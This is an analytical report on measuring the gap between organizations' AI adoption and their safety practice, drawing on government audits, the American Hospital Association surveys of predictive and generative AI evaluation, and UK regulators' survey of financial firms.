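# Measuring how far organizations' AI safety practice lags behind deployment

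## Adoption, safety practice and the lag between them

Hospitals, banks, manufacturers and government departments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in live operations to flag patients at risk, score loan applicants, draft letters and answer questions from staff. Their safety practice is whatever they do to find and limit the harm their AI can cause. It can include testing a system before launch, monitoring it afterwards, naming a person who answers for it and responding when it fails. Safety practice often lags behind adoption, and regulators, auditors and researchers have tried to measure by how much.

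The United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) listed 82 operational uses of AI in its 2024 inventory. Its rules require every IT system to have an "authorization to operate", a senior official's formal decision to accept the system's security risk, before it goes live. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA OIG, 2026), an inspection by the department's inspector general, found that 73 of the 82 began operating without this authorization. Two of the other nine lacked the required documents. The inspectors, who did their fieldwork between July 2025 and March 2026, blamed a process that put implementation ahead of controls.

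USDA had nonetheless appointed a chief AI officer, written compliance plans and published an AI strategy, all required by the end of September 2025. It then missed the December deadlines for updating its IT policies and writing a generative AI policy. Asking whether the department had an AI strategy would not have revealed that it had only nine authorizations.

### Four levels of safety practice

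Studies of "AI governance" or "responsible AI" measure at least four things under those names: whether a policy exists, whether it covers the organization's systems, whether people do the work well, and whether the organization has enough people to keep doing it.

Among these safety practices, a policy takes the least effort to produce and is the easiest for an outsider to see. *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026 by the AAA-ICDR Institute, an arm of a dispute-resolution body, reports a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organizations with revenues of at least $100 million. About 87% said their organizations had formal AI principles or policies, and 22% said these worked effectively in practice. Both figures are leaders' judgments of their own organizations, but the leaders had little reason to understate how well their policies worked.

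Coverage is how far the rules reach. In the same survey, 72% of organizations applied governance while developing and testing a system, but only 44% did so when monitoring how it performed after deployment. Coverage also depends on who decides which systems a rule applies to. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined chat tools that clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used in care and documentation. It found that VA had not classed them as "high-impact", the label that triggers testing before deployment and human oversight, and that VA leaders compared them to search engines. A more specialized tool for clinical notes received the label and its safeguards. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) points to an incentive behind such choices, since the 70 government bodies it examined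 stood to gain from classifying their systems as low risk. An agency that measures coverage only among its high-risk systems can therefore improve the figure by relabelling some of them as low risk.

The quality of a safety practice is harder to measure than its presence. Public health researchers had the same problem when they counted how many mothers and children had received a service, because the counts showed little about whether it had helped. *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* describes their solution, "effective coverage", which includes the quality of a service as well as its receipt. *Recommendations for Using Health Service Coverage Cascades to Measure Effective Coverage* explains that a group convened by the World Health Organization and UNICEF recommended measuring it as a cascade, a series of ratios that follows the target population through its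 care and shows where losses occur. The AI equivalent would start with the systems in use and measure how many were reviewed, how many were reviewed competently, and how many had their faults fixed.

Whether a review catches an error can depend on the reviewer's expertise. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rollout of Scout, an AI tool that Duke University's health system built to search and summarize patient records. In April 2026 clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task noticed that the model occasionally misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error. A reviewer without that knowledge would have passed the task, and it would still have counted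 as reviewed.

The last level is capacity, the amount of competent review, monitoring and response an organization can deliver in a given period. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the US tax agency (IRS) by Congress's audit office, shows how fast demand can outgrow capacity. The IRS inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, 77 of them still in development. During 2025, one IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked full- or part-time on AI. They supported AI work in general, so their loss measures review capacity only indirectly.

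Being able to oversee AI also doesn't guarantee that an organization will do it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI developers' own research, distinguishes the oversight an organization needs, the oversight it could deliver and the oversight it achieves, and notes that cost or negligence can lead a capable organization to forgo the work. How often staffing is the real constraint is disputed. Only 6% of the leaders in the AAA-ICDR survey named adequate resources as what most separates effective governance from ineffective, but these leaders ran large organizations. A review of hospital studies, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reports that most hospitals lack the resources to govern AI, but cautions that the studies do not show that this shortage causes the other failings.

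These levels can move in different directions because they respond to different events. A written policy stays in place as the organization buys more AI, but each purchase lowers coverage until someone reviews it. A manager can restore coverage by making reviews quicker and shallower, and past reviews still count toward coverage after experienced reviewers leave. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found a split of this kind in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which covers 161 empirical studies published from 2019 to August 2025. Awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and more companies had adopted toolkits and guidelines, but practitioners often still lacked expertise, training and organizational support. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, so they are weaker evidence of how large the split is than of its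 existence.

### Coverage, uncovered stock and lag

The gap is the difference, at one moment, between the AI an organization has in use and the AI that has received a stated safety practice. Suppose it has N systems in use and has reviewed R of them to a stated standard. Then:

- **Coverage** is R/N, the share of systems reviewed.
- **Uncovered stock** is N − R, the number still unreviewed.
- **Lag** is the time since N stood at today's R.

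For USDA, N is 82 and R is 9, so coverage is 11% and the uncovered stock is 73. If the standard also requires complete documents, R falls to 7 and coverage to 9%. The standard concerns security, so even full coverage would not show that the AI gave correct answers.

Different measures of the lag can give conflicting results. For example, a hypothetical firm starts the year with 20 AI systems, 10 of them reviewed, and ends it with 60, 42 of them reviewed. The share of systems reviewed rises from 50% to 70%, but the number of unreviewed systems also rises, from 10 to 18.

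| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use (N) | 20 | 60 |
| Systems reviewed (R) | 10 | 42 |
| Coverage (R/N) | 50% | 70% |
| Uncovered stock (N − R) | 10 | 18 |

The firm added 40 systems and completed 32 reviews. Coverage rose because 32 reviews for 40 new systems is a rate of 80%, above the 50% it started from. Uncovered stock also rose, because the firm added more systems than it reviewed. If both paces continue, coverage will approach 80% without reaching it, and uncovered stock will grow by eight systems a year. A manager and a safety officer could therefore truthfully disagree about whether the gap had narrowed, if one measured coverage and the other measured uncovered stock.

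The lag is the time since the firm had 42 systems. The firm started the year with 20 and added 40 at a steady rate, so it reached 42 after 22/40 of the year, or 6.6 months. The lag is now about 5.4 months.

The table doesn't show whether the lag of 5.4 months is better or worse than before, because that depends on how fast the firm was adding systems before the year began. If it was adding them at the same pace as during the year, it had 10 systems three months before the start, and the lag has grown from 3 months to 5.4. If it was adding only 10 a year, the lag has shrunk from 12 months to 5.4. The lag also depends on the shape of growth. If the number of systems had tripled by compounding instead of by equal steps, the firm would have passed 42 later in the year and the lag would be 3.9 months. With steady growth of g systems a year, the lag is (N − R)/g, which depends on the number of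 uncovered systems. With compound growth at a continuous rate r, it is ln(N/R)/r, which depends on the proportion covered. Reporting a lag therefore requires the dates on which systems went live, as well as two totals.

The lag also does not measure how long any particular system has waited for review. A firm that reviews its newest purchases first could have a lag of 5.4 months even though a credit model it uses has run unreviewed for three years.

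All three measures depend on N, which is often uncertain. USDA compiled its inventory by asking the owners of AI uses to report them once a year, and USDA OIG could not verify that the list was complete. GAO found that the IRS's inventory omitted AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases. Such omissions make an organization look safer than it is, because unlisted systems have probably not been reviewed. If the invented firm has 10 unlisted, unreviewed systems, its coverage is 60% instead of 70%, and its uncovered stock is 28.

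The unit of counting can matter even more. Duke's users can save a prompt in Scout and reuse it on other patients, and by August 2026 they had saved 752 of these tasks. Two had completed approval for the whole health system, so coverage by task was 0.3%. But Scout itself had passed security review and received institutional approvals before the system-wide launch, so coverage by platform was one out of one. Saved tasks also accounted for only 19% of the 80,465 uses that Yeh and colleagues analyzed. All of these denominators are valid, but a coverage figure means little unless it is reported with the one it uses.

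Many surveys count organizations instead of systems. If a share A of organizations use AI, and a share p of those follow a given practice, then the share of all organizations using AI without the practice is A(1 − p). Suppose adoption rises from 40% to 70% while the share of adopters that test their AI rises from 50% to 65%. Testing has become more common among adopters, but the share of all organizations using untested AI has risen from 20% to 24.5%.

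The formula works only if p is a share of users. The hospital review cited above reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and 44% assessed them for bias. If the 44% refers to the users, about 36% of all hospitals used models without assessing bias. If it refers to all hospitals, the share is 21%. In either case, a hospital with one model counts as much as a hospital with fifty, and a hospital that assessed only one of its models may count as having assessed them all.

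### Where the numbers come from

Five kinds of evidence supply these figures, and each sees some levels of practice better than others.

- **Survey:** organizations describe their own practice, with the limits that self-description brings, as in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority.
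- **Supervisory review:** a regulator obtains firms' records and questions their staff, as the Australian Securities and Investments Commission did for ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024), which covered 624 AI uses at 23 financial firms.
- **Audit:** an independent examiner compares what an organization did with a stated rule, as at USDA.
- **Scoring of published documents:** researchers grade what companies disclose, so that Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, could report that 48% of 1,000 companies disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) could give 12 AI developers a median score of 20% for risk governance.
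- **Incident record:** someone counts harms and near misses after the event, which requires a channel for reporting them, and VA OIG found no channel at VA specific to safety events from AI-generated documentation.

### When a lag becomes dangerous

Some lag is to be expected. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) attributes it to "speed asymmetry", meaning that an employee can adopt a new AI tool in minutes, while a governance instrument takes months or years to develop and put into effect. The paper is conceptual and measures no lags, but ASIC reached a similar view after examining real firms. It reasoned that because governance is slow to change, any gap is likely to widen as adoption increases.

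Monitoring has a further delay that hiring more staff cannot remove. According to *Validation is not enough*, a hospital that runs a sepsis alert typically has to wait days to weeks for coding or chart review to show which patients had sepsis. Until then, the hospital can watch for missing data or a change in how often the alert fires, but it cannot know how often the alert was right.

That excuse does not cover checks an organization could finish before launch. ASIC wants governance to lead the use of AI, and USDA OIG warned that fixing security and privacy problems after implementation is much harder and more expensive. Duke's arrangement falls between these positions because it requires more evidence as more people use a saved task. A single user needs no further evidence but must check every output. A group of up to about five needs a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness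 and relevance, across at least five patient cases. For six to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs, and tasks approved for everyone undergo continuing automated checks. Under this scheme, 750 tasks without full approval may be tolerable if each task has few users and they check the outputs. Nobody has independently validated the thresholds, and the account of Scout was written by the institute that runs it.

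A lag becomes dangerous when the stakes are high, growth is fast or the harm is hard to reverse, and most of all when these coincide. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes two cases from American medicine. A sepsis model already in wide use performed poorly at standard alert thresholds, and a care-management algorithm systematically underestimated the health needs of Black patients. Both systems were influencing care before the people relying on them knew of the faults.

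When adoption grows faster, the same lag exposes more people to harm. Before Scout's system-wide launch, an average of 2.9 people a day used it for the first time, compared with 61 a day in the 29 days after. A defect that took 30 days to find would have affected about 90 new users at the earlier pace and about 1,800 at the later one. How much an organization can repair after finding a defect late depends on whether the harm is reversible. A clerk can still correct a badly drafted letter a month later, but a hospital cannot go back and treat last month's sepsis in time. When harm is irreversible, incident counts come too late to guide safety decisions, and an organization needs leading indicators, which are measurements that worsen before anyone is hurt.

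## What surveys of hospitals show

Much of the national evidence on how American hospitals check their AI comes from one questionnaire, the IT Supplement that the American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, sends out each year as part of its main survey. Since 2023 it has included questions on machine learning and other predictive models, which estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis or miss an appointment. Researchers have used the 2023 answers to report two figures for the share of hospitals using such models that evaluated them for bias, 44% and 73%, which are both correct but count different things.

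### Who answers, and what the AHA asks

The Office of the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP), part of the US health department, pays for the supplement. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a data brief by ASTP staff (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The AHA invites the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, to take part. It asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, answer by mail or online, and it follows up with letters and phone calls. The published results cover only non-federal acute care hospitals, which excludes VA hospitals. In 2023, 2,547 hospitals responded (58%), and in 2024, 2,253 did (51%).

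Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that hospitals that didn't respond were more often small, rural and outside any health system. Analysts correct for this by estimating each hospital's chance of responding from its size, ownership, region and similar traits, then weighting its answers by the inverse of that chance. A hospital with a 25% chance of responding counts as four hospitals, and one with an 80% chance counts as 1.25. In 2023, 1,696 of the 2,425 hospitals with usable answers (70%) used predictive models. The weighted estimate is 66%, because the kinds of hospital that respond less often are also less likely to use the models. Huang and colleagues caution that weighting corrects only for recorded traits. If hospitals with neglected AI programs respond less often than others of the same size and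 region, the results will still look too good.

The main question is what share of a hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". Respondents answer separately for accuracy, for bias and, since 2024, for evaluation or monitoring after deployment. They can choose all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

The AHA has since widened the questionnaire. Its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) repeated the evaluation question for generative AI, which produces text or images instead of risk scores. The latest version (American Hospital Association, 2026) adds AI agents to the list of technologies a hospital may use. It also covers six specific tools, including sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans, which count only if they are in routine use and past the pilot stage. Hospitals report who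 is accountable for evaluation and what share of their tools they have development and testing information for. The 2026 survey has separate evaluation questions for predictive and generative AI but none for agents, so it will measure how many hospitals use agents but not how many evaluate them.

### How one survey gives both 44% and 73%

The lower figure became widely known through a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. The study drew on answers from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% evaluated the models on their own data for accuracy and 44% for bias, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

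Chang and colleagues analyzed the same survey and published the breakdown behind such figures. Out of every 100 hospitals that used predictive models in 2023:

1. 44 had evaluated all or most of their models for bias.
2. Another 29 had evaluated some or a few.
3. The remaining 27 had evaluated none or did not know.

Counting only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models gives 44%, while counting all that had evaluated at least one gives 73%. For accuracy, the corresponding shares are 63% and 80%.

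The *Health Affairs* percentages match the stricter count, and *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* confirms that they refer to "most or all" of a hospital's AI products. Both analyses start from the same 1,696 hospitals, the number MedTech Dive gives for the *Health Affairs* study. They differ by two points on accuracy (61% and 63%), perhaps because they weighted responses or handled blank answers slightly differently.

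Others often omit the words "all or most" when they cite the results. The Fierce Healthcare article leaves them out, so a reader could conclude that 56% of the hospitals had done no bias evaluation at all, about twice the true figure. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* makes the same omission with the 2024 monitoring results, reporting that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after implementation. That is the share that monitored all or most of their models, while 79% monitored at least some.

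The 44% is a share of hospitals with models, so the higher of the two earlier estimates, 36% of all hospitals, is correct. That 36% includes hospitals that had checked some or a few of their models for bias. Only about 18% of all hospitals used models without reporting any bias check.

The stricter figure measures coverage better, but it still counts hospitals instead of models. "Most" could mean 51% of a hospital's models or 95%, and the AHA does not ask how many models a hospital has. The survey therefore cannot show what share of the models in American hospitals anyone has evaluated.

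### The hospitals that do not know

In 2024 the looser figures were 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring. Chang and colleagues also reported how many hospitals answered "don't know", which allows a fuller breakdown. The last row of this table is the remainder after subtracting the other answers.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
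| All or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few models | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| None | 3% | 5% | 3% |

The monitoring column has no 2023 counterpart because the AHA first asked that question in 2024. In the web version of ASTP's brief, the chart description dates the monitoring figures to 2023, but the note beneath the chart gives the correct year.

The table is based on the assumption that the analysts kept "don't know" answers in the total, so hospitals that gave them count as not evaluating. The brief's appendix lists "don't know" as an answer option without explaining how the analysts treated it. The notes under the charts suggest that they kept these answers for evaluation, because the adoption note lists both blank and "don't know" answers as removed, while the evaluation note lists only blanks.

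A second analysis of the 2024 answers supports this reading. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 65.6% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, and it appears to have kept all 1,752 such hospitals in its total. If Chang and colleagues had removed the "don't know" answers, putting them back would cut their 71% to about 60%. That would be hard to reconcile with 65.6%, even allowing for Everson and colleagues also counting hospitals whose models ran outside the records system.

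Counting only hospitals that gave a definite answer in 2024 raises the share that had evaluated at least one model for bias from 74% to about 94%. Among these hospitals, 72% had evaluated all or most of their models. Almost no hospital said that it evaluated none, and most of those outside the 74% had a respondent who could not say.

Dropping these hospitals for that reason would be too generous. Some may well evaluate their models in a department that the respondent never hears from. But if the person who knows most about a hospital's IT does not know whether anyone has tested its models for bias, responsibility for the work is at best unclear. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in more basic knowledge. In 2024, 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier. The increase may be partly due to who filled in the form. Poor record-keeping could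 also contribute, and a hospital without an inventory of its models can only guess what share of them it has evaluated. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% reported enforced policies on keeping an inventory of their AI and tracing its origins.

### Which hospitals lag

Small, isolated and independent hospitals use less predictive AI, and those that use it evaluate less of it. The next table gives the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues. The evaluation columns show what share of the hospitals using predictive AI checked all or most of their models. The brief defines "critical access" hospitals as those with fewer than 25 beds that are at least 35 miles from another hospital.

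| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
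| Other records vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The widest gaps in evaluation are between independent hospitals and those in health systems. Part of the reason may be that the survey question accepts data from "your hospital or health system". An independent hospital has to do its own evaluation, but a system with 20 hospitals can evaluate a model once and all 20 can truthfully report an evaluation, even if few of the patients in the test came from the smallest hospitals.

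For-profit hospitals are an exception to the idea that evaluation rises with adoption. A smaller share of them use predictive AI than of nonprofit hospitals (69% versus 80%), but they report the highest evaluation rates of any ownership group: 83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% for monitoring. In 2023 their figures for accuracy and bias were also identical, at 85%. This uniformity suggests that a few large chains each gave the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, the 222 for-profit responses represent far fewer than 222 separate evaluation programs.

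The groups that evaluate least do not necessarily have the most unchecked AI. Multiplying the columns shows that about 26% of all independent hospitals and 33% of all hospitals in systems used predictive AI without reporting that they had checked most of it for bias. The share is higher for hospitals in systems because so many more of them use the technology. An individual model is more likely to go unchecked in an independent hospital, but a policy aimed only at independent hospitals would miss most of the hospitals with unchecked models.

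### Buying models from the records vendor

Most hospitals get at least some of their predictive models from the company that sells their electronic health record system. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive models had some from this vendor, 52% had some from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. Nong and colleagues found that 24% of hospitals using models in 2023 got them only from their records vendor.

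They also found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally, which they attribute to the two tasks needing similar expertise. A hospital that builds a sepsis model must employ people who can extract patient data and compare predictions with outcomes, and the same people can test a model the hospital has bought. A hospital that switches on a model already included in its records system needs no such staff, so it can adopt AI without being able to check it. The survey cannot show that buying a model causes less evaluation, since richer hospitals may be able to afford both development and testing. Local testing is more important for a bought model, because the vendor may have developed it on quite different patients.

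The last two rows of the table show that customers of the leading vendor, Epic, evaluate more than other hospitals do. This seems to contradict the account above, but many Epic customers don't rely on Epic's models alone. In 2024, 56% of Epic customers that used predictive AI had also built models themselves, compared with 38% of other vendors' customers. The brief compares these groups without adjusting for hospital size or system membership, so it does not isolate the effect of the vendor.

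Nong and colleagues suggested other reasons why hospitals forgo evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical capacity or financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and believing that nobody requires the work (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk evaluated more often than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers thought this might reflect a mistaken belief that administrative models carry less risk. Billing was the fastest-growing use between 2023 and 2024.

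Vendors could make up for some of this by telling hospitals how they built and tested their models. A federal rule required certified records vendors to supply the information users need to evaluate AI tools. According to *The VIBE-HI framework*, a rule that ASTP proposed in December 2025 would remove the requirement for "model cards", short summaries of a model's design, data and performance. Hospitals with no data scientists would lose the most, because the vendor's account may be their only evidence.

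### Generative AI and note-taking tools

Generative AI has spread through hospitals much faster than information about how hospitals check it. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used it within their records system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) covers the 2025 survey, to which 55% of hospitals responded. Of the 2,203 hospitals analyzed, 77% used generative AI in some form, and 61% used it within their records system, which is the figure comparable to 31.5% in 2024.

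Note-taking accounts for much of this. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used "ambient documentation" tools, which record a conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note. This was the most common of the 16 uses on the questionnaire, ahead of predicting inpatient risk (70%). About a third of hospitals used generative AI to write discharge summaries (34%) or to summarize charts when one nurse hands over to another (33%). If one of these summaries omits a drug or gives the wrong dose, the error could reach the next person treating the patient.

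In its 2025 questionnaire, the AHA asked hospitals what share of these tools they had evaluated for accuracy, what share for bias, and what share after launch. Richwine and colleagues reported on adoption, suppliers and uses, but not on the answers about evaluation. As of December 2026, more than a year after the AHA finished collecting the answers, there appears to be no published national figure for how many hospitals evaluate their generative AI.

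Indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. Only 29% of hospitals with generative AI had developed any of it themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI, and Richwine and colleagues think that much "self-developed" AI consists of adapted commercial models. If in-house development goes with local evaluation for generative AI too, generative tools will have received less local evaluation. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI after adjustment for size, vendor and other traits, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant. These hospitals, which have relatively little experience of evaluating AI, are therefore adopting generative AI at close to the usual rate.

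Everson and colleagues looked for a direct link between evaluation and early adoption. They counted how many of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models, then compared this with its use of generative AI in 2024:

| Checks applied to predictive models | Already used generative AI |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| One | 61% |
| Two | 55% |
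| All three | 40% |

Hospitals with no checks were slow to adopt generative AI, probably because many lacked the staff and money to either adopt it or check it. Among the rest, hospitals with more checks adopted it more slowly. Among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year, those with all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those with one, after adjusting for other traits. The hospitals best able to evaluate generative AI were often still waiting to use it when less careful ones had started, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether caution caused the delay.

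In a more recent industry report, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, Pennic (2026) writes that 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had dedicated data environments for testing it. These figures come from a trade publication's summary and cover health systems instead of hospitals, so they deserve less weight than the federal figures and are not comparable with them.

### What a "yes" leaves unknown

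A hospital can report that it has evaluated a model without saying when, on how many patients, or what it found. The questionnaire gives "sensitivity or specificity" as examples of accuracy but sets no minimum. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model correctly flags. Suppose a small hospital tests a sepsis alert on past admissions that include ten sepsis cases, and the alert catches seven. Its measured sensitivity is 70%, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. This hospital and one that had tested the same alert on thousands of cases could both answer "yes" when asked whether they had evaluated its accuracy. Testing for bias is harder still, because it requires dividing those ten patients into groups. The smallest hospitals would therefore need to pool data with others, even if they became more willing to evaluate models.

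The monitoring question is looser. It covers "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model once, a month after launch, counts the same as one that tracks errors every week. A hospital that last tested a model three years ago, before the vendor updated it, could also report having evaluated it.

*Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital administration and documentation, and found that good average quality could coexist with serious errors and a large burden of checking for staff. The 2025 and 2026 questionnaires give "usefulness of generated text" as the example of accuracy for generative AI. A hospital could therefore report an evaluation after only asking clinicians whether they find the draft notes useful, without comparing any note with what the patient said.

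The person answering may also know little about the work. A chief information officer usually completes the form, but hospitals often hold others accountable for evaluating predictive AI. In 2024, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, and 41% named IT staff, the least common of the five options. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable party, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model in turn. That arrangement depends on each party having a distinct job, but the AHA's question does not cover how hospitals divide the work. It also does not cover whether anyone has the authority to switch off a model that fails its evaluation, or whether any hospital has done so.

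## What regulators' surveys of financial firms show

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which together regulate Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms, have surveyed firms on how far banking's layered checks on models extend to AI. In their fourth survey, published in October 2026, nearly all the firms that answered the detailed questions had a policy on AI, but only about half monitored their AI once it was in use.

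### Who answered the British survey

The regulators ran the survey themselves, and firms could choose whether to take part. In the law firm bulletin *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Berchem (2026) urged all firms to respond before the survey closed on 31 July. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included the questions on AI agents. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the participating firms, not as a comprehensive assessment of the sector.

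Of the 196 firms, 86% used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024, but the regulators cautioned that changes in respondents and in the survey's scope limit the comparison.

A survey in India shows how much an adoption figure can depend on which firms answer. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) surveyed 612 supervised institutions holding close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them (20.8%) were using or developing AI. The central bank attributed the low figure mainly to small institutions. The smallest class of urban co-operative banks reported no AI, and 27% of the 171 non-bank finance companies used it. British finance may well be ahead of Indian finance, but small British firms without AI also had little reason to answer a voluntary questionnaire about it.

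The detailed British results come from 105 firms. Even if the regulators had picked these firms at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Firms that volunteer for a long questionnaire on AI probably also pay more attention to AI than those that don't, which would make their controls better than those of the sector as a whole.

### Controls before and after launch

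Firms were much more likely to have controls that apply before launch than ones that apply afterwards. The figures below come from the Bank of England survey.

| Control | Share of firms reporting it |
|---|---|
| Firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
| Human sign-off | Over 90% |
| Review before launch | Over 90% |
| Ongoing monitoring of live systems | About half |
| Testing for data leakage | About half |
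| Periodic re-review | About half |
| Incident playbook | Fewer than half |

A review before launch examines one version of a system, on the data available at the time and for the use its owners intend. All of these can change. Suppose a lender tests a credit model on past applicants and approves it in January. In spring the lender starts advertising on a new website, which attracts younger borrowers with shorter credit histories than the people in the test. In summer a supplier replaces the software that extracts applicants' income from their bank statements, so the model starts to receive slightly different numbers. By autumn, staff who were supposed to treat the score as one of several considerations are rejecting everyone below a cut-off.

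The lender could still truthfully report having a policy and a review before launch. Monitoring could have picked up the first two changes through a shift in the mix of applicants or in the share the model recommends. The third change is harder to see in the data because the model is behaving as before. A periodic re-review would be more likely to find it, if the reviewers asked staff how they used the score.

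Human sign-off can continue after launch if a person approves each decision, but that person sees one case at a time. If the approval rate for one group of customers falls from 60% to 50%, each rejection may still look reasonable, so someone has to total the decisions to notice the change.

Sign-off also becomes harder as systems act faster and do more. The Bank of England and the FCA convene a group of practitioners from banks, technology companies and universities to discuss AI. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that keeping a "human in the loop" could become difficult as firms adopt agents and move AI from the back office into dealings with markets. One member thought that errors could become hard to detect, and that firms might need to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs.

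The lack of incident playbooks, which set out in advance who does what when a system fails, also matters because switching a system off can cause disruption. Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that stops a faulty system but holds up payments across the financial system. A firm that has not worked out which services depend on its AI, and how staff would run them without it, would have to do so during the failure.

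Like the hospital figures, these percentages count organizations, not AI systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the ten firms with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. The share of systems belonging to firms that monitor their AI would therefore be at least 43% if all ten of the largest users monitored, and at most 57% if none did. A firm that monitors some of its systems also may not monitor them all.

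### What firms know about the AI they buy

Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of their important in-house systems, while 24% claimed deep knowledge of the ones they bought. Wraight adds that 81% relied on assurances from vendors and on contracts. A contract can require a supplier to share test results or pay for a failure, but a bank cannot learn from it how well the supplier's model works on the bank's own customers.

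Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI that firms reported, but firms' true dependence on suppliers is probably greater. The Bank of England's 2024 survey defined a third-party system as one where a supplier does most of the development or deployment, so a bank that builds its own application around another company's language model could count it as in-house. This practice is common. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on answers from 352 financial firms worldwide, found that 63% ran internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Some of the British firms that claim deep knowledge of their in-house systems may therefore be unable to inspect the models those systems run on.

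Suppliers can also change a system after a firm has approved it. Members of the Bank of England consortium said that firms may have limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice, and little information about how a model's design or performance has changed. The 2026 survey found that some supplier updates go live automatically, but only 48 firms answered that question, so the answers may not reliably show how common this is.

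An automatic update bypasses the controls that firms are most likely to have, because the firm makes no new launch decision that would trigger a review or sign-off. If a supplier updates a model every month and a bank reviews it once a year, the bank examines one version in twelve. It could notice a fault in the other eleven only through monitoring, which about half of firms do not report doing.

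When the regulators asked firms what made governance hard, 54% chose applying the principles of model risk management to models from vendors, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or strongly influence. Banks use model risk management to validate a model, record its limits and decide who may use it, and much of this process relies on access to the model's design and data.

Britain's Treasury has designated four of the largest suppliers, the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start supervising them directly on 13 July 2026. This oversight covers only resilience, so it could help keep a cloud service running but would not establish whether a credit model on that service treats applicants fairly. Banks and insurers remain responsible for checking what they buy.

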